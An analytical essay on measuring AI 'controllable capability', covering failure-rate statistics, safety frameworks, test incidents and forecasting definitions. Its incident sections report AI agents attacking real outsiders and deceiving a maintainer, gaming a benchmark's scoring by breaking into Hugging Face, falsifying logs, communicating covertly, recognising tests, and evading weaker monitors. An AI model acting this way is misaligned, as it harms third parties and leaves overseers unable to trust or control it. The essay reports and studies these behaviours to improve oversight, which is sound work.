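The premise about reliance is plausible for ordinary work. A business that gave System A 20 tasks on each of 250 working days, with broad permissions, could expect 150 serious failures a year, or about three a week. The business would be unwise to count A's 80% success rate as part of its own capability. In mathematics, people can use a proof from a system they don't trust, but only because they can check the proof and confine the system while it works. Checking and confinement are forms of oversight, so the same system could have high controllable capability in mathematics and very little in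 running a company's computers.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that a truly general intelligence would question an order when carrying it out became absurd or ruinous. On this view, an AI that pursues its instructions whatever the consequences is not fully general. If this is right, lack of control is a kind of incapability, and a good enough test of general intelligence would detect it, so the definition of the frontier would not need to change.

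This seems true of some failures but not others. An agent that deletes a database because it misread a request has shown poor judgement, and a more capable agent might have asked for clarification. But an agent that breaks into a well-defended server has shown great skill at hacking, whether or not it reflected on its plan. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems are still risky. People have to defend against what the agent can do, and whether its intelligence is really general makes little difference to that.

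The reliance premise also leaves out harm. Suppose a system escapes its developer and spreads across the internet, a scenario that worries Amodei. Nobody oversees it, so it has no controllable capability, and under the naming thesis it would no longer count as part of the frontier just when people most needed to track it.

If the frontier includes only systems under human control, rules for "frontier" models, such as the compulsory tests that Microsoft wants, could exclude the most dangerous ones. A defender of this definition can reply that people would still track an escaped system as the leader in raw capability, but that works only if everyone who now uses "frontier" to decide what to watch changes their wording.

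Amodei offers some evidence that companies compete for recognition. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts staff. If Amodei's account is accurate, reputation can change what companies do, at least where they compete for scarce researchers.

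Redefining "frontier" as capability under human control probably wouldn't change competition much. Customers pay for work, and governments want military and scientific strength, so companies would keep pursuing raw capability under another name. OpenAI argues that cautious developers need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Those rules would matter much less if the prestige of being called the frontier could make up for falling behind.

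If leading the controllable frontier became valuable, companies would also have a reason to declare themselves leaders. Outsiders can rerun many capability tests on a public model, but the reported rate of serious failure depends on how the developer monitors the model, what it counts as serious and which incidents it records. A company could pick easy tasks, define "serious" narrowly and claim the lead.

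Independent evaluation is the natural remedy, but Karpf's article explains how it can fail. Amodei compares outside evaluators with employee-like access, such as those now working with Anthropic, to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that enforcement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

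Money is a large part of the problem. Karpf says he keeps seeing ads for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. An evaluator who works beside these people, with the same skills and a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, isn't really independent of it, and has only as much authority as the company allows.

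Suleyman raises more practical obstacles. According to Herrera, he thinks companies still have to find a neutral third party, work out what embedded evaluation would involve, decide when it should start and agree on the details with regulators. None of this makes the control account incoherent, but its rankings would mean little until an inspector could fail a company without its permission. Microsoft's proposal for compulsory government testing is therefore the more promising route.

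The third premise, that a title should reward reliable abilities, can be criticized for mixing description with approval. This criticism is only partly right. Whether System B causes serious failures in fewer than 0.5% of tasks is a matter of fact, and someone who disliked B could establish it. Approval comes in when people choose the limit and decide what counts as serious. Moving the limit from 0.5% to 3% changes the leader from B to A, so a title that is supposed to describe the state of technology depends heavily on that choice. Publishing results at several limits would help, because readers could then apply their own.

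Slower developers might also claim a lead that they hadn't earned. Suppose a third company has System C, which completes only 30% of the tasks, with serious failures in 0.1%. If the limit on serious failures is 0.1%, C is the only system that qualifies, so it is the frontier. A company that is behind on raw capability would therefore have an incentive to lobby for a very strict limit.

The definition partly protects against this. A system that refuses every task has no serious failures, but it has no successes either, so it can't lead. System B's lead at 0.5% is fair because B does more work than A at that standard. C's claim to lead at 0.1% might be just as fair for running a nuclear plant, where the strict limit makes sense, but it would be misleading as a general claim to lead the field.

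These objections seem to defeat the naming thesis but not the credit thesis. Redefining the frontier would risk hiding the most dangerous systems, and its effect on competition is doubtful. People can credit developers for keeping their systems under control without calling those systems the most advanced.

### Reporting both quantities

One compromise is to publish two figures for each system, its raw capability and its controllable capability. The invented cases show how this works at a limit of 0.5%.

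| Invented case | Raw capability | Controllable capability |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 50% |
| System A with the better monitor | 80% | 80% |
| System A after escaping its overseers | 80% | 0% |
| System B | 65% | 65% |
| System C | 30% | 30% |

Reporting both raw and controllable capability keeps the escaped system in the comparison. Its raw score is still 80%, and its zero for controllable capability serves as a warning. C's cautious developer can't claim an overall lead, because C is last on both measures. B gets credit for leading on controllable capability until A's developer improves its monitor.

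System A's 30-point gap between the two figures represents tasks that it can complete but that nobody can safely let it do with current oversight. If companies published this gap every year, people could see whether the pacing thesis was being violated, which neither figure could show alone. But the gap would also close if a developer made its model worse at everything, so readers need both figures as well as the difference.

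Nadella (2026), in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, instead separates the frontier of what intelligence can do at the limit from the frontier of what people can achieve with it and at what cost. He places the debate about pacing and safety under the first and devotes his essay to the second, which he calls the frontier of economic utility. This second frontier overlaps with controllable capability, since work that ends in disaster has little economic value, but the two can differ. If an expert has to spend an hour checking each of System A's tasks, A's controllable capability may be high while its economic value is close to zero. A cheap system that does useful work with almost no supervision could have high economic value but low controllable capability.

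Reporting both raw and controllable capability still leaves some problems. Journalists will probably headline the larger figure, and a company can exaggerate its controllable capability if nobody else measures it. The word "frontier" on its own is better used for raw capability, because people calling for pacing and compulsory testing already use it that way, and because leaving out the most capable system when it is uncontrolled would hide more danger than including it. The other figure can be called the "controllable frontier" or, in Microsoft's term, the "safe frontier", though "safe" implies a guarantee that no system with a failure rate above zero can meet.

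The controllable figure also has to come with its conditions, so that other people can test it. For example, a report should say "65% of these office tasks, with one trained reviewer and serious failures below 0.5%" rather than just "65% controllable".

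## How controllable capability could be measured, and what the evidence shows

Testing a claim such as "65% of these office tasks, with one trained reviewer and serious failures below 0.5%" takes three measurements. Testers need to know how many of the tasks the system completes under the stated permissions. They also need to know how often it attempts something serious that nobody authorised, such as attacking an outsider's computer, and how often its overseers notice the attempt and stop it in time. The last two measurements determine how many serious failures get through:

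serious failure rate = rate of attempts × (1 − chance of stopping an attempt in time)

If a system makes a serious attempt in 2% of tasks and its overseers stop 95% of those attempts, 0.1% of tasks end in a serious failure.

The rate of attempts measures willingness, a term used here only for how a model behaves, not for what it wants or feels. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats willingness as separate from capability. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that capability tests establish what a model can do, while alignment tests have to establish whether it will misbehave, and calls alignment tests "still nascent".

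### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A run of 100 trials without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 3%, 600 support 0.5%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. If the testers see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a claim of 0.1% needs about 4,700 trials.

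To pass reliably, a system needs a true failure rate far below the limit. A system with a rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

Other industries have stricter standards. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. It would take 300,000 hours without a serious failure, or about 34 years for a single agent, to show that an AI agent fails no more often than that. A company could make the time manageable by running thousands of agents at once, but someone would still have to check all 300,000 hours for failures.

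The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Restoring the 0.1% bound would take 30,000 trials, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test. Testers would also have to know how often the model recognises a test, which they can only estimate.

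Measuring attempts and oversight separately seems to require far fewer trials. To support a failure rate of 0.1%, testers could show that the system makes serious attempts in at most 2% of tasks, which takes 150 trials with no such attempt. They could then plant 60 harmful actions and check that the overseers stop every one, which shows that they miss at most 5%. This takes 210 trials instead of 3,000, or about 255 if both bounds must hold together with 95% confidence. But the method works only if overseers catch real attempts as often as planted ones, and there is some evidence that they don't.

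### What companies' safety frameworks already test

The nearest existing practice is the if-then safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They set a threshold for a dangerous capability and a standard for safeguards that the company has to meet before it goes ahead with a model that has that capability.

The top capability level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Earlier models reached only the level below, "High". Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical". A developer that acts on a danger tests cannot rule out takes on the burden of proof, as it would under a test of controllable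 capability.

For the second threshold, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is stricter with accounts OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI also says it monitors everything an agent does, including its written reasoning, and uses an alignment test that can block a model from internal use.

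This resembles a test of controllable capability. The company establishes what the model can do without protections, then asks whether the protections are good enough to let people use it. But the refusal rate only covers misuse, and many serious failures are actions that nobody asked for. The refusal rate is also hard to convert into a failure rate, because a determined user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company can close the account, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

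The frameworks also don't require a company to report how much useful work the safeguards leave possible, which a test of controllable capability would.

The standard for "good enough" is often a judgement in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on claims such as that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Arguments of this kind can draw on evidence that a count of trials leaves out, such as how the company trained the model. They also suit catastrophes, which researchers can't study through repeated trials. But careful readers could disagree about whether "somewhat likely" is enough, and outsiders could not use such claims to rank companies.

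Companies have also tested their oversight less thoroughly than their models. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the company had deliberately tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, but not the full system. Anthropic had also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. A day is too short to learn much about an agent that may spend more than a day on one task.

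### Raw capability: the cyber range

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a test of what OpenAI's models could do on AISI's hardest cyber range so far with no one trying to stop them. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely measure hacking ability. This one has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

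Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this range, at 95% confidence, which is enough to establish the ability. AISI spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer. AISI said the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical".

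The test measures only raw capability. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show how often an attack by the public version would succeed against a defended company. It also isn't evidence that the model would attack without permission, because breaking in was the assigned task.

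The same range could be used to test controllable capability. Companies hire people to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and an AI system could do that job if it stayed within the machines it had permission to attack. AISI would have to specify those machines, add a monitor and people able to intervene, and count the runs in which the system exceeded its permission. 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. A government or a large AI company could afford that, but results from one network would be weak evidence about others.

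### Willingness: Mythos 5 and the replays

A cybersecurity exercise that went wrong provides evidence about willingness. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models in July 2026, having left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

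Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those runs, out of the 43 in which AISI tested it, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The conditions were also unusual, because some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

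AISI then investigated whether the model would behave the same way with better information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers restarted the task from a summary of the original run, with a simulator in place of the real internet. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it usually said that this would harm a real person. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

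The instruction clearly helped, but 3 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%. A developer could not rely on such an instruction to keep failures below 0.5%. The experiment also shows that a model's answers about right and wrong can poorly predict what it does in the middle of a long task, so a questionnaire can't replace a test of behaviour.

In a larger experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasons the models gave when they did not.

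| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
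| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Opus 5.5 on the rate of attempted delivery in exercises like these. These bounds are optimistic because they count repeats of the same exercise as independent trials. If a model's behaviour depended only on the exercise, the repeats would add no information, leaving 100 independent trials and a bound of 3% for both models.

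GPT-5.5 also shows that a rate of 0% can mean little outside the test that produced it. In the replays of the original incident, it often continued an attack that was already under way. Even in the 100 exercises, it sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders. It never tried to deliver one, but according to its reasoning this was mostly because an attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same willingness might have gone ahead, which is a reason to repeat tests of willingness whenever a model's raw capability improves.

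Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays either, which is more encouraging. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have become better behaved or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra correctly concluded in 89% of its runs that the simulator had made up the results of its actions. It might be more careful with real people, so its figure of 32% may be too high as an estimate of real behaviour.

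The experiment is therefore good at finding bad behaviour but can't reliably show its absence. A rate of 60% is alarming even if the true rate is half that. A rate of 0% could mean that the model is safe, that it failed to find a way to attack, or that it detected the test.

### Failed oversight: the Hugging Face break-in

In the same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not meant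 to release.

Many of the agents could not complete their tasks as instructed because the benchmark had faults. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

The attack is evidence about willingness as well as oversight, but it is hard to turn into a rate. About 58% of the agents that used the shared channel took part, and over 90% of those that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began did. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably fewer than 4% of all agents took part. The 700 that did also recruited and helped one another, so for counting trials, the attack is closer to one very large failure than to 700 independent ones.

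Testing each agent alone could have missed the problem. METR found that the group achieved things that single agents of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. If a company plans to use agents in groups, each trial has to test a whole group. At 1,200 agents per trial, 3,000 clean trials would take 3.6 million agent runs.

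The agents used the channel from 8 July until at least 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off from its systems. METR's report documents this failure of oversight, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such failures are, because assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope. The cyber filters were off for the test, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

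In AISI's own incident, detecting the problem took much longer than stopping it. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, through general security monitoring of its network rather than anything designed to watch the test. Staff stopped every run within an hour of that alert, then found most of the other cases by reading back through the records. Better detection would therefore have reduced the damage far more than faster shutdown.

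Some failures stay hidden for much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while preparing records for METR, the company found some records that the search had missed, including one of a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. The scan was deliberately broad, and the model probably had no opportunity to attack anyone in most of those records, so the failure rate should not be calculated as four in 481 million.

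Reviewing records also works only if the records are accurate and someone can read them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 Hugging Face records contained actions that the agents had falsified. METR found only small experiments of this kind, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time and tended to accept the other agents' excuses.

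### When the system is more capable than its overseer

Using AI to oversee AI is probably unavoidable at this scale, and it becomes harder when the overseen system is the stronger one. Engels and colleagues studied this with four games in which one model tried to deceive or escape and another tried to stop it. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points above its overseer in general ability, a lead that would win it about 91% of the votes on a chatbot arena. The estimates allow for a chain of oversight, in which each trusted model helps to check a slightly stronger one.

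| Game | Overseer's job | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap widens. If real oversight worked only this well, it would contribute very little to control. With overseers who stop 51.7% of attempts, a system could stay within a 0.1% limit only if it made serious attempts in at most 0.2% of tasks. With overseers who stop 9.4%, it could make them in at most 0.11% of tasks, barely more than the 0.1% allowed with no overseers.

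Real oversight differs from these games in ways that could make it better or worse. Escape was only simulated, and the hidden faults in the programs were often obvious to people. A real overseer can also use permissions, logs and human help. I would put more weight on the difference between the games than on any of the four numbers. The same gap in ability left the overseer with an even chance in one game and about one in ten in another, so the form of oversight matters a great deal.

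Overseers can improve their chances by looking at how a model reaches its decisions. The easiest way is to read its written reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

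Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In its attacks, Mythos 5 often argued on poor evidence that its real targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because similar reasoning made the model's actions look acceptable. So overseers may not catch real attempts as often as planted ones. If testers plant attempts with openly malicious reasoning, they may find that a monitor stops 95% of them without discovering that it misses most attempts in which the model has convinced itself that its actions are acceptable.

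Interpretability research offers an alternative by examining a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to building tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of these tools already support monitors in production at the company, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A test of controllable capability could therefore include them as part of the oversight, but its designers shouldn't assume that they will catch what other methods miss.

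### What can be measured now

Testers can already measure how much work a system does under stated permissions by rerunning ordinary capability tests with the restrictions in place. They can also detect frequent misbehaviour, time how quickly people respond to an alert, and count how many planted attempts at misbehaviour a monitor catches. For a narrow set of tasks, these measurements could support a claim that the serious failure rate is around 1%, provided the model seldom recognised the tests.

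Tests can't support claims of a failure rate of 0.1% or less for models that often recognise when they are being tested. Nobody can yet measure how often overseers would miss a kind of failure they hadn't thought of, or how well they would oversee a system much more capable than themselves. A model's ability to evade monitoring, which Kaplan wants to include in a pacing scheme, is especially hard to measure because the most successful evasions would be missing from the results.

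Real use can fill part of the gap. A widely used system completes 3,000 tasks quickly, and a model that treated its real work as a test would have to behave well all the time. But an undetected failure is counted as a success. If monitoring detects only half of all serious failures, 3,000 tasks with no detected failure support an upper bound of 0.2% on the serious failure rate instead of 0.1%. If it detects a tenth, the bound is 1%. Setting the bound therefore requires knowing how good the monitoring is. Learning from real use also means that some failures will affect real people, which is tolerable for work on spreadsheets but much less so for work on power stations.

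Until monitoring improves, the most dependable measurements will be of systems whose permissions make serious failures impossible. If an agent can't send anything out of a sealed environment, its willingness to attack outsiders matters much less. As AISI (2026) wrote in October, after its own incident, a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But restrictions on a computer are themselves software, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network twelve times out of twelve. Testers who rely on a sealed environment would therefore have to show that each new model can't break out of it.

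## How the choice of definition changes a forecast

Suppose a forecasting site posts the question "When will frontier AI complete a month-long software project?" Two people who expect the same events could give answers most of a year apart, because the question doesn't specify which frontier counts or who would check. Here are four ways to make the question precise. All but the third use the same 50 projects, each about a month's work for a skilled programmer.

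1. When will any developer have a model, released or not, that completes at least half the projects?
2. When will a model that any paying customer can use complete at least half the projects?
3. When will a public model score at least 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)?
4. When will a system complete at least half the projects with one trained reviewer and serious failures in fewer than 0.5% of runs?

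The index version replaces the projects with a score of 180, in the hope that a model with that score could do them. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in early November, with a score of 174. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, reaching 180 would take about five more months.

In this invented timeline for 2027, the four versions resolve on four different dates:

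| Date | Invented event | Version that resolves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | A company's internal model completes 27 of the 50 projects | Any internal model |
| 12 April | A rival's public model scores 181 on ECI but completes only 19 projects | Index score |
| 1 July | The first company releases its model, which completes 26 projects with safeguards on | Best public model |
| 1 December | With a better monitor, the same system completes 25 projects within the failure limit | Stated oversight |

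Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of success by the end of April would score 0.09 on the internal-model and index versions of the question, where success came in time, and 0.49 on the public-model and oversight versions, where it did not.

Some of the dates have a fixed order. A developer has a model before releasing it, so the internal version can't resolve later than the public one. Anyone who gives the public version a 40% chance of resolving by July must give the internal version at least 40%. The oversight version can't resolve before the internal one, provided both allow the same harness, but it could resolve before the public one if a company learned to oversee its system well before releasing it. The index version could resolve before or after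 any of the others.

Secrecy can also make the internal version resolve wrongly. If the company reveals its February result only in July, a question that closed in April will already have resolved "no". Something similar could have happened in 2026. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from late September, puts the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview about five months earlier, around April. Outsiders resolving a question in March about the strongest existing model would not have known about it.

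### How far behind are open-weight models?

The choice of definition also changes estimates of how far one group of developers trails another. A lag in time is a difference between two dates:

lag = date of the trailing model − date when a leading model first reached the same score

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind public closed models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to reach that level, at the start of September. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, because it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

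Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had already opened the model to paying users on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from then, the lag was 52 days. Kimi scored 55 on the version of Artificial Analysis's other index in use that day, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was newer than Fable 5.1, so that index would give an even shorter lag.

Open-weight models look further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, Barry used a version of ECI for cyber skills and estimated a lag of six to seven months. This is compatible with Raschka's estimate of three months because the two cover different skills and models. Barry's leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi's weights weren't out yet.

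Kimi might not have changed the cyber figure much anyway. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A developer can therefore be close to the frontier overall but choose to stay further behind it in one field.

The measured lag also varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Contamination would produce such a difference, so a question about the gap should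 specify whether it uses public or private tests.

A gap in points doesn't convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, on ECI between January and May 2026. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months of progress. Closed models may have improved faster than the trend in that period. The method of calculating the lag can also make it shorter. If the top closed score jumps from 150 to 158 and an open-weight model then reaches 151, the lag is only the time since the jump, even though the gap is 7 points.

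All these lags compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, because Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score in June. If Anthropic's February version of that class was already as good, Ergo was nine to ten months behind Anthropic's internal models. Amazon may also have had Ergo for some time before releasing it, so a fair comparison of the two companies' research would need private dates for both.

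If the frontier is defined by controllable capability, there may be no lag to measure. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that an earlier model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. If the developer has to be able to stop misuse, such models don't qualify, however well they score on benchmarks. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can restrict and monitor its own staff's use. For that hospital, the lag in controllable capability might be only a few months.

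### How fast is AI advancing?

Google DeepMind has given two apparently conflicting accounts of the pace of its AI progress. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

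Both statements could be true. AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before, if other sources of progress weaken. For example, if AI multiplies the pace by 1.3 while harder problems multiply it by 0.77, the overall pace stays the same. The statements were also made more than a month apart, and Google released two stronger models in between. Still, a forecaster who needs to know whether Google has sped up should give more weight to the October report, because it rests on a measured trend, while "a major factor" is not quantified.

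Anthropic seems to have accelerated more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that the company is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't be surprised if the company were progressing at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

Different measures of the frontier imply very different changes of pace:

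| Measure | What it covers | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's base models | About 7 times as fast |
| METR's estimate | Anthropic's overall progress | About 2 times |
| Time horizon | Best models on tasks a program can grade | About 1.2 times |
| ECI | General ability of public models | No clear change, though the latest record is above the trend |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Google's own models | No significant change |

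The time-horizon figure is rough, because it compares METR's doubling time of 131 days with a later report of 3.6 months. These differences change a forecast substantially. An ability that was two years away at the old pace is still two years away at Google's reported pace, but 20 months away at 1.2 times the old pace, 12 months at twice and less than four months at seven times. That last estimate is the least credible, because the fall in OpenAI's loss hasn't produced a similar jump in the other measures.

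Counting releases gives a stranger forecast. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who found that a simple regression on release dates predicts a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Hammond doubted that daily releases would make sense and suspected that new models would by then be private by default. If he is right, the number of public releases could fall to almost nothing just as research speeds up.

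A single forecasting group can find progress both behind and ahead of the same scenario. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* described in detail how AI might advance from 2025 through 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario if METR was right about Anthropic.

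The February figure combines many quantitative predictions about the world, while the November figure concerns how much AI speeds up research inside one company. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, concludes that progress on AI research abilities is faster than in *AI 2027*. That is a fair reading of METR's estimate, but the estimate does not show that AI in general is ahead of the scenario.

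### What past forecasts were about

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

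Some of that delay may come from how the frontier is defined. A chief executive who has seen an internal model can honestly say that AI will do something within six months, even though the public may not get a model that does it until much later.

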